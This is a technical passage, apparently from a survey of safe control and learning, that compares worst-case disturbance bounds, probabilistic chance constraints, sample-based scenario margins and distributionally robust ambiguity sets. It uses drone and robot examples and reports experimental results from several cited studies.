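### A bound large enough to be certain

Suppose the braking drone flies towards the wall at 1 m/s and starts braking 1 m away, which is just enough distance to stop in a wind of 0.5 m/s². If the wind is actually 0.6 m/s², the drone slows at only 0.4 m/s² and hits the wall at 0.45 m/s. A wind 20% above its bound therefore causes a crash here, whereas it caused only a 20% overshoot for the position-holding drone.

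The obvious precaution is to assume a larger bound. The table shows how this shrinks the set of states from which the controller can guarantee safety in Li and colleagues' first test system, treated in continuous time. The system must stay within 2 m of the centre of a room and below 2 m/s, and its controls can accelerate it at up to 1 m/s². The last column gives the size of the set as a share of all permitted combinations of position and speed.

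| Assumed maximum disturbance | Worst-case stopping distance from 1 m/s | Share of permitted states that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 m | 83% |
| 0.5 m/s² | 1 m | 67% |
| 0.8 m/s² | 2.5 m | 42% |
| 0.9 m/s² | 5 m | 30% |
| 0.99 m/s² | 50 m | 9% |
| 1 m/s² | cannot stop | 0% |

If the assumed bound on the wind is 0.9 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance from 1 m/s is longer than the room. Above 1 m/s², the wind can overpower the controls, and no state is safe. A designer who has never recorded a gust above 0.5 m/s² but wants to be certain has no obvious point at which to stop raising the bound, and a bound that is certainly large enough may leave the agent unable to do anything useful.

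### Revising the bound from data

Supporters of bounds reply that the designer need not fix the bound in advance. Fisac and colleagues' framework starts with a cautious bound and replaces it as the system collects data. Their theory models the disturbance as an unknown but fixed function of the state, *d*(*s*), which covers whatever the flight model leaves out.

First, the system measures its acceleration, subtracts the acceleration its model predicts and records the difference as a noisy observation of *d*. It then estimates *d* at every state by fitting these observations with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby states have similar values. Each estimate consists of a mean and a standard deviation, which is larger where the system has little data.

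The new bound at each state is an interval around the mean. If the designer wants 95% confidence and *d* has a single component, the interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. With three independent components, each interval must extend 2.39 standard deviations either way, which gives 98.3% confidence for each component and 95% for all three together. The system then solves the reachability game again with these intervals as the opponent's limits. The safe set can grow where the data show small disturbances.

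Solving the game takes time, and conditions may change before the new solution is ready, so the framework keeps checking the old bound against new observations. Suppose the Gaussian process gave a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² at some height, so the bound there was ±0.98 m/s². New measurements then move the mean to 0.8 m/s² without changing the standard deviation. The probability that the true disturbance lies within the bound falls from 95% to 64%. If this is below a threshold the designer has chosen, the safe action takes over, even if the drone is well inside its safe set. The agent regains control once the probability rises back above the threshold.

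This check covers only the drone's current state. A stronger version would calculate the probability that the bound holds at every state with a given safety value, such as the 0.3 m in the earlier example, which would give a lower limit on the probability of staying safe for all time. But numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once, so the researchers used the local check in their experiments. The local check guarantees only that, with at least the threshold probability, the safe action will keep *V*ₕ from falling at that moment.

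### What happened in flight

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on quadrotors that learned to control their height. In the first flight, the learning controller started with all its weights at zero, so it let the quadrotor fall. The safety controller, using a fixed disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s², applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. The two controllers then alternated for a while near the edge of the safe set. After about 40 seconds the learner made the quadrotor climb, and after about 60 it roughly followed its target heights, the lower of which was only 10 cm above the floor. The quadrotor never crashed, but the interventions slowed learning because data from the safety controller's actions gave little information about how well the learner's own commands would work.

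In the second flight, the system started with the same bound but could revise it. After 10 seconds of data and about 2 seconds of computation, it adopted a new bound that turned out to be too small. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new intervals, and the confidence check repeatedly kept it away from the ground. A second revision, based on 20 seconds of data, gave a safe set between the first two in size, and the check did not have to intervene again.

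In the third experiment, which used a fan, the quadrotor repeatedly struck the ground. With the confidence check switched on, it detected the unexpected force near the floor and avoided that region for the rest of the flight. The researchers had switched off revision of the bound, which stayed at its original ±2 m/s², so the improvement came from the check alone.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a few flights of a system with only two state variables, height and vertical speed. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, extended the approach to a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables. At 50 grid points per variable, the full grid would have about 10¹⁷ points. They split the model into two four-variable systems and one two-variable system, which is possible near hover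 because the three axes barely affect one another. An update then took 3.1 hours on a 2015 laptop. Starting from the previous solution cut this to 22 minutes, and solving first on a coarse grid cut it to 2 minutes. While an update runs, the quadcopter has to stay in a smaller region where the old bound still holds.

### The probability inside the bound

A bound estimated this way loses the main advantage of a bound, which is that it requires no assumed distribution. The 95% interval is correct only if the Gaussian process is a good model of the disturbance. The designer chooses the general form of the model, and the system estimates from its data how quickly the disturbance varies between neighbouring states. A sharp change that does not yet appear in the data can fall outside the interval.

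The 95% also applies to each state separately. If the bound failed independently at each of 25 states, the probability that it held at all of them would be only 28%. The real probability is higher because failures at neighbouring states tend to occur together, but how much higher again depends on the model.

The framework also treats measurement errors as independent, so ten readings of one long gust count as ten pieces of evidence about that place. The interval can then narrow around a value that will be wrong once the gust ends. Fisac and colleagues suggest giving recent observations more weight when conditions change slowly, by treating time as another input to the Gaussian process. This would also require an estimate of how fast conditions change.

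### Wind that varies from place to place

Neural networks can represent safety values for systems too large for a grid, but retraining one during a flight is impractical. One solution is to prepare safety values for several disturbance levels in advance and switch between them as the measured wind changes. Tonkens and colleagues point out that each safety value is computed as if the wind will never exceed the current level, so a drone descending into a windy street may be unable to climb out by the time it measures the stronger wind.

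SPACE2TIME prepares the drone for wind that gets steadily stronger. If the wind's acceleration changes by at most 0.2 m/s² per metre and the drone flies at 3 m/s or less, the acceleration it experiences from the wind can increase by at most 0.6 m/s² per second. This converts variation in space into variation in time, so before the flight a neural network can learn safety values for different rates of increase. The method also needs a refuge where the drone can withstand even the maximum wind, such as the open air above the buildings.

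During the flight, the drone measures the wind and how fast it is changing. If the wind is now 0.5 m/s² and rising by 0.3 m/s² per second, it could reach its maximum of 2 m/s² in 5 seconds. The filter permits only actions from which the drone can still reach the refuge within that time.

Tonkens and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone in a model city where the wind was strongest near the ground. The drone received wind measurements four times a second and had to visit ten goals. They ran 50 flights for each method, computing the safety values on a grid or with a neural network.

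| Assumption about the wind | Safety values | Flights with a violation | Average closest distance to the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the current level | Grid | 96% | 1.09 |
| Maximum everywhere | Grid | 0% | 1.95 |
| Keeps increasing at the measured rate | Grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| Stays at the current level | Neural network | 90% | 1.19 |
| Keeps increasing at the measured rate | Neural network | 34% | 1.02 |

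The drone that assumed the maximum wind everywhere was always safe, but it often stayed in the region where it started. The neural network version of SPACE2TIME failed in a third of its flights, largely because the network had learned inaccurate safety values. Many of these failures happened outside the windy areas.

In five trials with a small real drone, SPACE2TIME had no crashes, while switching between levels led to four. The researchers simulated the disturbances by adding them to the drone's position readings, because such small drones are very sensitive to uneven gusts.

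The method still assumes a known maximum wind and a known limit on how fast the wind can change over space. Assuming that the wind always increases at the fastest possible rate would be safest, but Tonkens and colleagues consider this too cautious and use the measured rate. In the example above, the wind could start to increase at 0.6 m/s² per second, and the drone would then have 2.5 seconds instead of 5. Frequent measurements reduce this risk but do not remove it.

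### Disturbances inside a learned model

Some tasks have no obvious physical quantity to bound. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The result depends on how oily the spatula is, which the robot cannot see. The robot uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state.

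Their method, LUCID, lets the opponent replace this predicted distribution with a worse one. The replacement must be close to the original in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It must also avoid latent states unlike any in the training data, because a network can predict physically impossible things.

The researchers use data to limit the KL divergence available to the opponent. They run the world model on held-out trajectories and record the largest mismatch between prediction and observation in each one. They then set the limit so that about 99% of these trajectories stay within it. This procedure, called conformal prediction, makes no assumption about the distribution of the errors, but it requires the held-out trajectories and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

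Seo and Bajcsy first tested LUCID on a simulated car whose true safe set they could calculate. The car saw only images, and random disturbances shifted its position. With the calibrated limit on disturbances, the filter missed 6.6% of the unsafe states and raised a false alarm in 2.3% of the safe ones. Halving the limit increased the missed unsafe states to 27.1%, while doubling it increased false alarms to 73.3% of safe states.

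In a simulated task where a robot arm had to slide one block onto another, the researchers varied the block's mass, friction and bounciness. LUCID reduced failures from 54% to 19% for one learned policy and from 42% to 24% for another, and both completed the task more often. Without the rule against unfamiliar latent states, the filter was so pessimistic that neither policy ever completed the task. On a real robot serving eggs from spatulas with different surfaces, the filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

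A spatula stickier than any in the recorded data would break the exchangeability assumption. The filter may also weaken the assumption, because its interventions can take the robot into situations that are rare in the recorded trajectories.

### Errors in the estimated state

Apart from LUCID, which works from camera images, these methods assume that the controller knows the system's state. A drone that only estimates its position may already be in the unsafe set when its estimate reaches the edge of that set. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, include this estimation error in the game. The state becomes the drone's estimate and the uncertainty its filter computes. The opponent controls the wind and how much each new measurement differs from what the filter predicted.

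These differences have no strict upper limit, so the researchers cut them off at a chosen number of standard deviations, typically three. They also enlarge the obstacle by three standard deviations of the position error. In two dimensions, a drone outside the resulting unsafe set has at least a 98.9% chance of being clear of the obstacle at any given moment.

The researchers simulated a quadrotor flying past an obstacle in the worst-case wind, with 2,000 flights for each method. A standard reachability filter that treated the position estimate as exact had collisions in 70.8% of flights. The new filter had none when its cutoff was three standard deviations, and had collisions in 1.55% of flights when the cutoff was two. A large fixed safety margin also prevented every collision, but it made the quadrotor react farther from the obstacle.

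The new filter was more restrictive in a pursuit game with deliberately poor sensors. It reduced the collision rate from 25–31% to 0.1–2.5%, depending on the initial uncertainty, but it intervened in at least 91% of runs to do so. Its unsafe set was on average 13.6 times as large as the standard one at the lowest uncertainty and 37 times as large at the highest.

The 98.9% applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole flight can be much higher than 1.1%. The figure also requires Gaussian errors and a filter that calculates its uncertainty correctly, which depends on the noise model. In the earlier example, the drone's Kalman filter assumed gusts half as strong as the real ones and calculated an error of 12.5 cm when the true error was 18.3 cm. If the filter underestimated the error this much in both directions, a margin of three calculated standard deviations would cover only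 about two real ones. The guaranteed limit on the probability of contact at any moment would then be 12% instead of 1.1%.

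## Bounding the probability of failure under an assumed distribution

Much real noise has no maximum that a designer could defend. Suppose the gusts are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the designer bounds them at six standard deviations, or 0.6 m. A push at least that large towards the wall occurs about once in a billion seconds. With this bound, the position-holding drone needs 6 m of clear space, because a steady push of 0.6 m would carry it that far. Even nine-tenths of that distance would take 22 such pushes in a row. If the designer instead accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the drone is past the limit at any given moment, 1.1 m is enough.

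With a probability target, the designer must state how much risk is acceptable, and the drone no longer has to plan for events that will never happen in its lifetime. Teuwen and colleagues make a similar case for probabilistic barrier functions. They argue that barrier functions for bounded disturbances work well when the designer can estimate the disturbance range tightly, but are otherwise inapplicable or too cautious.

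### How the normal distribution limits exploration

A learning agent has to try actions other than those its policy currently prefers. Okawa and colleagues have the agent add a normally distributed random term with mean zero to the policy's action. Their method calculates how widely this term may vary in each state.

Take the drone beside the wall. Let *m* be the gap it can expect after its next move, including any average drift from the wind. Exploration adds a random move with standard deviation σₑ, and the wind adds a push with standard deviation σ_w. Both are normal and they are uncorrelated, so the actual gap is normal with mean *m* and standard deviation √(σₑ² + σ_w²). The drone stays clear of the wall with probability at least *q* exactly when

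√(σₑ² + σ_w²) ≤ *m* / Φ⁻¹(*q*)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(*q*) is the number of standard deviations that leaves a probability of 1 − *q* in one tail.

For *q* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*q*) is 2.33. With σ_w = 0.1 m and an expected gap of 0.5 m, the exploratory moves can have a standard deviation of up to 0.19 m. If the expected gap is 0.3 m, this limit falls to 0.08 m. If the gap is below 0.23 m, the wind alone breaks the condition, so the method stops exploring and takes a cautious action that still meets the target. If the system has already left its limits, the method uses a short sequence of actions that is very likely to bring it back.

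The full rule also allows for a simplified model of the dynamics by subtracting from *m* a bound on the model's error, which the designer has to supply. If there are several limits, the rule divides the permitted failure probability equally among them. It also sets a stricter target than the designer asked for, to make up for the steps the system spends recovering.

The researchers tested the rule on a simulated pendulum that had to keep its rotation speed below 6 rad/s in either direction with 95% probability at each step. After the adjustments, each of the two limits has an initial target of 98.7%, or 2.24 standard deviations. The disturbance changes the speed with a standard deviation of 0.1 rad/s, which requires a margin of 0.22 rad/s. The simplified model ignores gravity, and the bound on that error adds another 0.74 rad/s. Exploration stops once the predicted speed passes 5.04 rad/s,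 and most of the 0.96 rad/s margin comes from the worst-case bound rather than from the normal distribution.

In 1,000 simulated episodes with the pendulum, and again with a two-jointed robot arm, the rule met the 95% target at every time step, while an earlier version that ignored disturbances did not. The disturbances came from exactly the normal distribution that the method assumed, so these tests do not show how the rule performs when that distribution is wrong.

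### The inequality that fails

The proof treats the system staying within a limit with probability at least *q* as equivalent to the predicted state being at least Φ⁻¹(*q*) standard deviations from that limit. This equivalence holds for normal noise. With other noise, Φ⁻¹(*q*) can be the wrong number of standard deviations even if the designer has the right standard deviation, so keeping that distance no longer guarantees a probability of at least *q*.

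Okawa and colleagues note that the method could handle other disturbances if another transformation restored that implication. Cantelli's inequality provides one that works for every distribution with the given mean and variance. It replaces Φ⁻¹(*q*) with √(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which is 9.95 for *q* = 0.99. The drone would then have to aim for a gap of 1 m instead of 23 cm.

At a 99% target, an error in the assumed mean or variance of the wind can raise the failure rate more than an error in the shape of its distribution. Suppose the drone aims for a gap of exactly 23 cm without exploring, and hits the wall in 1% of steps if the wind is Gaussian as assumed. If the wind instead follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same variance, the rate rises to 1.4%. If the wind is still Gaussian, an unexpected breeze of 5 cm a second towards the wall raises the rate to 3.4%, and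 gusts 1.5 times as strong as assumed raise it to 6%.

Exploration also makes it harder to see the shape of the wind's distribution. At an expected gap of 0.5 m, the wind contributes only about a fifth of the total variance. The rest comes from exploration noise, which the method draws from a normal distribution. Close to the wall, exploration shrinks to zero, so all the variance comes from the wind.

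### A cautious policy to fall back on

Wendl and colleagues limit expected total cost, as in a CMDP. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy, the "policy prior", learned in a simulator or from recorded data. At each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the prior. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the prior immediately.

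The method makes the estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty wherever its learned model is uncertain. The penalty is proportional to β/σ, where β sets the width of the model's confidence intervals and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

The Gaussian assumption allows the division by σ. Suppose two models predict average next positions 1 cm apart, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Their next-state distributions then overlap by 96%, so the expected future costs cannot differ by much, even if the cost jumps at some distance from the wall. If the wind instead always pushes the drone exactly 10 cm one way or the other, the distributions do not overlap, and the difference in cost could be large. Wendl and colleagues say that their assumption can be relaxed to a richer class of sub-Gaussian distributions. Including every sub-Gaussian distribution would need a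 different argument, because this two-valued wind is also sub-Gaussian.

With everything else fixed, overestimating σ makes the penalty in this formula smaller, and possibly too small for the real noise, even though overestimating noise is usually the cautious choice.

These details matter less in the experiments, where the method estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks and the researchers choose the size of the penalty. In one experiment, they broke the Gaussian assumption by adding noise drawn uniformly between −η and η to the agent's actions, which ranged from −1 to 1. They tried six values of η from 0 to 0.25, using priors trained with η = 0. According to the paper, SOOPER stayed within its cost limits on every task and its performance did not drop.

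This is good evidence that the method tolerates moderate actuator noise, but the test was fairly gentle. The noise never moved an action by more than an eighth of its range, so it included no rare extreme events, and nothing disturbed the state directly. The agent also kept learning while the noise was present. Only the prior had been trained without it, and training on varied simulators had made the prior cautious. The cost limit applied to an average, so an occasional bad episode could occur without exceeding it.

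Wendl and colleagues conclude that safety can hold under very general noise as long as the prior satisfies the constraint. The designer therefore has to know that the prior is safe under noise it was not trained on. Their best evidence may come from a real remote-controlled car with delays in its steering and position measurements. The car stayed within its limits throughout five training runs and ended with roughly twice the prior's reward.

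### From one step to a whole journey

If a system inside its safe set has a probability of at most δ of leaving it at each step, its probability of leaving within *N* steps is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ. A designer who accepts a 10% risk over 20 steps can therefore allow a risk of about 0.53% per step.

Teuwen and colleagues build a safety filter on this rule. They represent each obstacle as a shape with flat sides, and the filter checks that the system's predicted position clears at least one side by a sufficient margin. The margin is a quantile of the noise perpendicular to that side, which for Gaussian noise is again Φ⁻¹ times the standard deviation.

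They compared it with a method by Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025) restricted to Gaussian noise. That method gives each state a score of exp(−*ah*), where *h* is the barrier function and *a* is a constant the designer chooses. The score is 1 at the edge of the safe set and higher outside. If the expected score rises by at most β per step, the probability of leaving the safe set within *N* steps is at most the starting score plus β*N*.

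In a corridor 1 m wide, the comparison used *h* = 0.25 − *p*², where *p* is the distance from the centre line. The expected score therefore involves the average of exp(*ap*²) after a random push. For Gaussian noise, this average has an exact formula if *a* is small enough. Laplace noise has heavier tails, which make the average infinite for every positive *a*, so the calculation gives no bound on the risk.

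The test simulated a four-legged robot in a corridor, with a policy designed to steer it towards a wall. With Gaussian noise and a permitted risk of 10% over 20 steps, the robot left the corridor in 3.7% of 5,000 runs with the new filter. The rate was 1.3% to 2.8% with Fushimi and colleagues' method, depending on the settings, and 0.02% with an older method by Cosner and colleagues. Because the permitted risk was 10%, these lower rates indicate unnecessary caution. When the permitted risk was 1%, the older method could not find an acceptable action. The new filter was also too cautious, partly because it reserved half the permitted risk for the wall that the robot was not approaching.

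Dividing the risk this way makes the tail matter even when the overall target is modest. The researchers also simulated a route with 13 obstacles, 150 steps and a permitted risk of 10%. That allows 0.07% per step, and splitting it equally leaves 0.0054% for each obstacle, which requires a margin of 3.87 standard deviations if the noise is Gaussian. The Student-t wind with 3 degrees of freedom would exceed that margin more than 60 times as often as intended.

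### A test with heavy-tailed noise

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) tests what happens when noise breaks the sub-Gaussian assumption. Safe Bayesian optimization tunes a controller's settings through a small number of experiments without trying a dangerous setting. Each experiment gives noisy measurements of the controller's performance and safety. The noise is in these measurements, whereas in the earlier examples it was in the system's next state.

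The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the scores and calculates a confidence interval for each setting. It only tries a setting if the interval, together with a limit on how fast the score can change between neighbouring settings, implies that it is safe. The classical intervals assume sub-Gaussian noise with a known scale *R*, which means that the noise ε satisfies

E[exp(λε)] ≤ exp(λ²*R*²/2) for every number λ

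For Student-t noise, the left side is infinite unless λ is zero, so no value of *R* is large enough.

In the first test, the noise was uniform between −0.001 and 0.001, and the classical intervals used *R* = 0.001. The classical and new algorithms performed about equally well, and both stayed safe. In the second test, the noise was Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom, multiplied by |*a*|/5, where *a* is the setting, and the classical intervals used *R* = 0.00001. The classical algorithm explored too optimistically and tried unsafe settings, while the new one stayed safe.

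This shows that the classical intervals can fail, but the heavy tails are probably not the main reason. At *a* = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.22, about 22,000 times the assumed *R*. Gaussian noise of that size would also make the intervals much too narrow. A Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom is close to a Gaussian except far from its centre. Its samples exceed two standard deviations in one direction 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a Gaussian, although they exceed four about 19 times as often. A run with *R* near 0.2 would have helped separate the effects of the tails and the scale. The paper illustrates the failure with a plotted example but does not report how often violations occurred.

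### Replacing the formula with samples

When the shape of the noise distribution is unknown, these researchers can use samples of the noise instead of the formula. Suppose the drone's designer records *m* independent pushes and takes the largest push towards the wall as the margin. Let *b* be the push that the wind exceeds exactly 1% of the time. The largest recorded push is below *b* only if all *m* pushes are, which happens with probability 0.99ᵐ. With 688 pushes, this is just under 0.1%. The designer can therefore be 99.9% confident that the wind will exceed the margin at most 1% of the time, whatever the shape of its distribution.

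The 1% in this statement is the risk from the next push, and the 0.1% is the risk that the recorded pushes were unusually weak. Reducing the 0.1% takes few extra pushes, because the number needed grows only logarithmically as that risk shrinks. Reducing the 1% takes many more, about 6,900 in total to bring it down to 0.1%.

Tokmak and colleagues use this argument, known as the scenario approach, to bound the size of the measurement noise in each experiment. They set the two probabilities to 10% and 0.1%. For a single measured quantity, that would take 66 samples, but their guarantee has to cover every experiment in the sequence. So they divide the 0.1% into ever smaller shares, which raises the number of samples to 71 for the first experiment and 171 for the 200th. The algorithm then combines the noise bounds into wider confidence intervals.

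The algorithm needs a way to draw samples from the true noise distribution, though they don't have to come from real experiments. In the heavy-tailed test, a computer generated them from the correct Student-t formula, so the new algorithm had the exact distribution while the classical one had the wrong scale. The researchers also tuned a simulated robot arm over 200 experiments without a violation, but they assumed Gaussian noise there. They leave noise models learned from data to future work.

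Teuwen and colleagues' filter can work directly from recorded disturbances. It sorts the recorded pushes by size and, when there is enough data, picks one below the largest. The number of pushes that exceed the true threshold follows a binomial distribution, so the filter can calculate how far down the list it can pick at a given confidence level. With 10,000 pushes, the drone's designer could use about the 70th largest and keep the same 1% risk and 99.9% confidence. The margin would typically shrink from 31 cm to 25 cm.

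The filter needs at least log γ / log(1 − δ) samples, where δ is the permitted risk and 1 − γ is the confidence. In the corridor, with a 10% risk over 20 steps and δ and γ each divided between the two walls, the filter needs 2,015 samples for 99% confidence, which is less than four minutes of data at ten measurements a second. Lowering the risk to 0.1% increases this to about 212,000 samples, or almost six hours of data.

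The researchers compared the new filter with a scenario method from *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, using 108,430 samples and a permitted risk of 10%. The robot left the corridor in 3.8% of 500 runs with the new filter and in none with the scenario method, so the new filter was less conservative. It was also faster, taking 1.3 milliseconds per step compared with 390 for the scenario method. Under Laplace noise and Student-t noise with 8 degrees of freedom, the new filter's failure rates were slightly closer to the permitted 10% than under Gaussian noise. This supports the claim that the filter does not depend on the shape of the noise.

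### What the samples have to match

The counting argument works only if the next gust comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Suppose the designer records Gaussian gusts with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the gusts at deployment are 1.5 times as strong. With the typical 31 cm margin from 688 samples, the risk per step is 2% instead of the guaranteed 1%. With the 25 cm margin from 10,000 samples, it is 5%. More data from the weaker gusts makes the drone less safe here because the filter uses a smaller margin when the sample is larger.

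The samples must also be independent. If each gust lasts ten seconds and the designer measures the wind once a second, 688 measurements contain only about 69 different gusts. The probability that all of them are below *b* is then 50%, not 0.1%. A designer who samples faster without recording for longer can reach the required number of samples without learning much more about the wind.

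## How distributionally robust constraints are built and solved

A designer with a long record of gusts usually knows roughly how the wind behaves, but not well enough to trust a single distribution. Distributionally robust methods treat the recorded or assumed distribution as an estimate and require the drone to stay within its limits under every distribution close to that estimate.

Let *m* be the gap the drone aims for, and count pushes towards the wall as positive. An ordinary chance constraint limits the probability that *w* ≥ *m* under one distribution. The distributionally robust version is

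max over Q in 𝒰 of Q(*w* ≥ *m*) ≤ 0.001

where 𝒰 is the ambiguity set. To define it, the designer typically chooses a nominal distribution P, a way of measuring the distance between distributions, and a radius. The constraint in a CMDP can take the same form, with the worst-case expected cost in place of the probability.

As in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, an imaginary opponent chooses the worst case, but it now chooses the distribution from which each push is randomly drawn. The opponent can make strong gusts more common, but it can send the worst gust every second only if the radius is large enough. Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport* that sets based on Wasserstein distance therefore connect the two earlier approaches. If no push can exceed 0.3 m in either direction, a radius of zero admits only the nominal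 distribution, while a radius of 0.6 m admits every distribution on that range, including one that always delivers the worst push.

### Sets on the noise and sets on the next state

The opponent can change either the distribution of the wind or the distribution of the drone's next state. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang and Blanchet, 2026) covers both cases. In its noise-robust model, the set contains every wind distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the nominal one, and the dynamics *f* stay fixed. In its kernel-robust model, each state-action pair has its own set of next-state distributions around the nominal one.

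For the drone beside the wall, the noise set and the next-state set are equivalent because the push adds directly to the gap. They differ once the state includes velocity. Suppose the wind changes only the velocity, and the next gap depends on the current gap and velocity. The next gap is then fixed under a noise set, but a next-state set lets the opponent change it, as if the drone could jump sideways. The next-state set is therefore more cautious about wind than necessary, but it also covers errors in *f*, which a noise set misses unless the designer counts them as part of *w*.

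A ball of noise distributions (all those within the radius) usually does not become a ball of next-state distributions. If gusts move the drone twice as far near the floor, a 2 mm radius on the wind becomes 4 mm on the drone's next position there and 2 mm elsewhere, except in a sheltered corner where the wind has no effect and the radius is zero.

Wang and Blanchet also distinguish opponents that see the drone's current action from those that don't. Suppose a drone has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and it crashes if a gust blows against the side it picks. If the opponent sees the choice and can send either gust, the drone always crashes. If the opponent has to choose the gust first, a drone that picks a side at random crashes only half the time. The best policy against an opponent that can't see the action is therefore usually random.

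### Three sets around one estimate

The choice of distance determines what the opponent can do. The earlier designer, for example, assumed Gaussian pushes with mean zero and a standard deviation σ of 0.1 m, and kept a margin of 3.09σ, or 31 cm, to limit the breach probability to 0.001 per second.

If the designer trusts only the mean and variance of this estimate, the ambiguity set contains every distribution that shares them. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of a push of *k* standard deviations or more towards the wall to 1/(1 + *k*²), so a target of 0.001 requires a margin of 31.6σ, or 3.16 m. A smaller margin would not be enough, because one distribution in the set reaches the bound. Under that distribution, the push is 3.16 m towards the wall in one second out of a thousand and 3 mm away from it in all the others.

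KL divergence, which LUCID used to limit its opponent, compares two distributions outcome by outcome. With finitely many outcomes it is

D(Q‖P) = sum over outcomes of Q × ln(Q/P)

and for continuous distributions an integral over densities replaces the sum. The divergence is zero when Q and P agree. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to an outcome that P rules out.

To raise the breach probability from *p* to *q* as cheaply as possible, the opponent multiplies the probability of every breaching push by *q*/*p* and scales down all the other pushes by a common factor. The divergence is then

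*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.001 and a radius of 0.01, the largest possible *q* is about 0.008. To bring that down to 0.001, the designer has to reduce *p* to about 17 in a billion, which takes a margin of 5.5σ, or 55 cm.

This opponent can only reweight pushes that are possible under the nominal distribution. If the designer uses the recorded gusts as the nominal distribution and none of them reaches the wall, the worst-case breach probability is zero however large the radius is.

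A Wasserstein-1 ball lets the opponent create new pushes but limits how far it can move probability on average. Suppose the nominal wind is perfectly calm, so all the probability sits on a push of zero, at a distance *m* from the limit. Moving probability *q* to the limit gives an average distance of *qm*, which cannot exceed the radius δ, so the worst breach probability is δ/*m*. Aolaritei and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of rare, extreme events: a ball of radius ε around a point allows a value *t*ε away with probability at most 1/*t*. With δ = 2 mm, a target breach probability of 0.001 requires a margin of 2 m. If the nominal wind follows the Gaussian estimate instead, the margin must be 2.34 m, because the opponent starts from the strongest thousandth of the gusts, which average 34 cm.

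| Ambiguity set | Worst breach probability, margin 31 cm | Margin for a worst case of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| The Gaussian estimate alone | 0.001 | 0.31 m |
| KL ball, radius 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.55 m |
| Wasserstein-1 ball, radius 2 mm | 0.026 | 2.34 m |
| Every distribution with the same mean and variance | 0.095 | 3.16 m |

A KL radius and a Wasserstein radius measure different things, so these figures do not rank the sets by caution in general. The KL ball includes Gaussian winds up to 10% stronger than the estimate, while the Wasserstein ball includes them only up to about 2.5%. But only the Wasserstein ball includes a wind that follows the estimate 99.9% of the time and otherwise pushes the drone 2 m. Even if those rare pushes vary as much as ordinary gusts, this wind's KL divergence from the estimate is about 0.19, or 19 times the KL radius. The set with a fixed mean and variance contains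 none of these winds because they all change the variance, but its 3.16 m margin happens to be wide enough for them.

Total variation does not depend on how far probability is moved, so a total variation ball of radius 0.001 includes distributions that move a thousandth of the probability to an arbitrarily strong gust. The Gaussian estimate already gives a breach some probability, so the worst-case probability of a breach stays above 0.001 however large the margin is.

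Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same weakness of KL divergence in other parts of reinforcement learning. When two distributions barely overlap, KL divergence can become undefined or depend mostly on regions where one density is almost zero. Wasserstein distance still measures how far apart they are.

### From a search over distributions to one number

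The δ/*m* rule was easy to find because the nominal distribution put all its probability at one point. With a realistic nominal distribution, the opponent must choose where to move the probability of every possible push. Wasserstein duality reduces this problem to a search over one number.

Let ℓ(*w*) be the loss from a push *w*, such as 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise. The opponent moves each nominal push *z* to some *z*′. It wants the average of ℓ(*z*′) to be as large as possible, while the average distance |*z*′ − *z*| stays within δ. Now charge the opponent a price λ for each metre. For any λ ≥ 0,

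E[ℓ(*z*′)] ≤ λδ + E[ℓ(*z*′) − λ|*z*′ − *z*|]

because the average distance is at most δ. The last term has no shared budget, so the opponent can choose the best destination for each push separately. Therefore

worst-case loss ≤ λδ + E_P[max over *z*′ of (ℓ(*z*′) − λ|*z*′ − *z*|)]

Every penalty gives a valid upper bound on the worst case, so the designer can look for the penalty that gives the lowest bound. A 2019 theorem by Blanchet and Murthy, on which Wang and Blanchet build, shows that under mild conditions this lowest bound equals the worst case.

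In calm air, the opponent either leaves the push at zero and gains nothing, or moves it to the limit and gains 1 − λ*m*. The bound is therefore λδ + max(0, 1 − λ*m*). Its minimum, at λ = 1/*m*, is δ/*m*, as before.

The same formula works directly on recorded gusts. Suppose the designer has ten, of which one would have left the drone 0.2 m short of its limit, another 0.3 m short, and the rest at least 0.5 m short. With a radius of 3.5 cm, the best multiplier is 1/0.3, or 3.33 per metre. The first term is then 0.117, the nearest gust adds 0.033, and the others add nothing, so the worst-case breach probability is 15%. A direct calculation gives the same result. Each gust has a probability of 10%. Moving all of the nearest gust's probability to the limit uses 2 cm of the radius, and the remaining 1.5 cm moves half of the next gust's. Even with 10,000 gusts, the formula would have only one multiplier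 to find.

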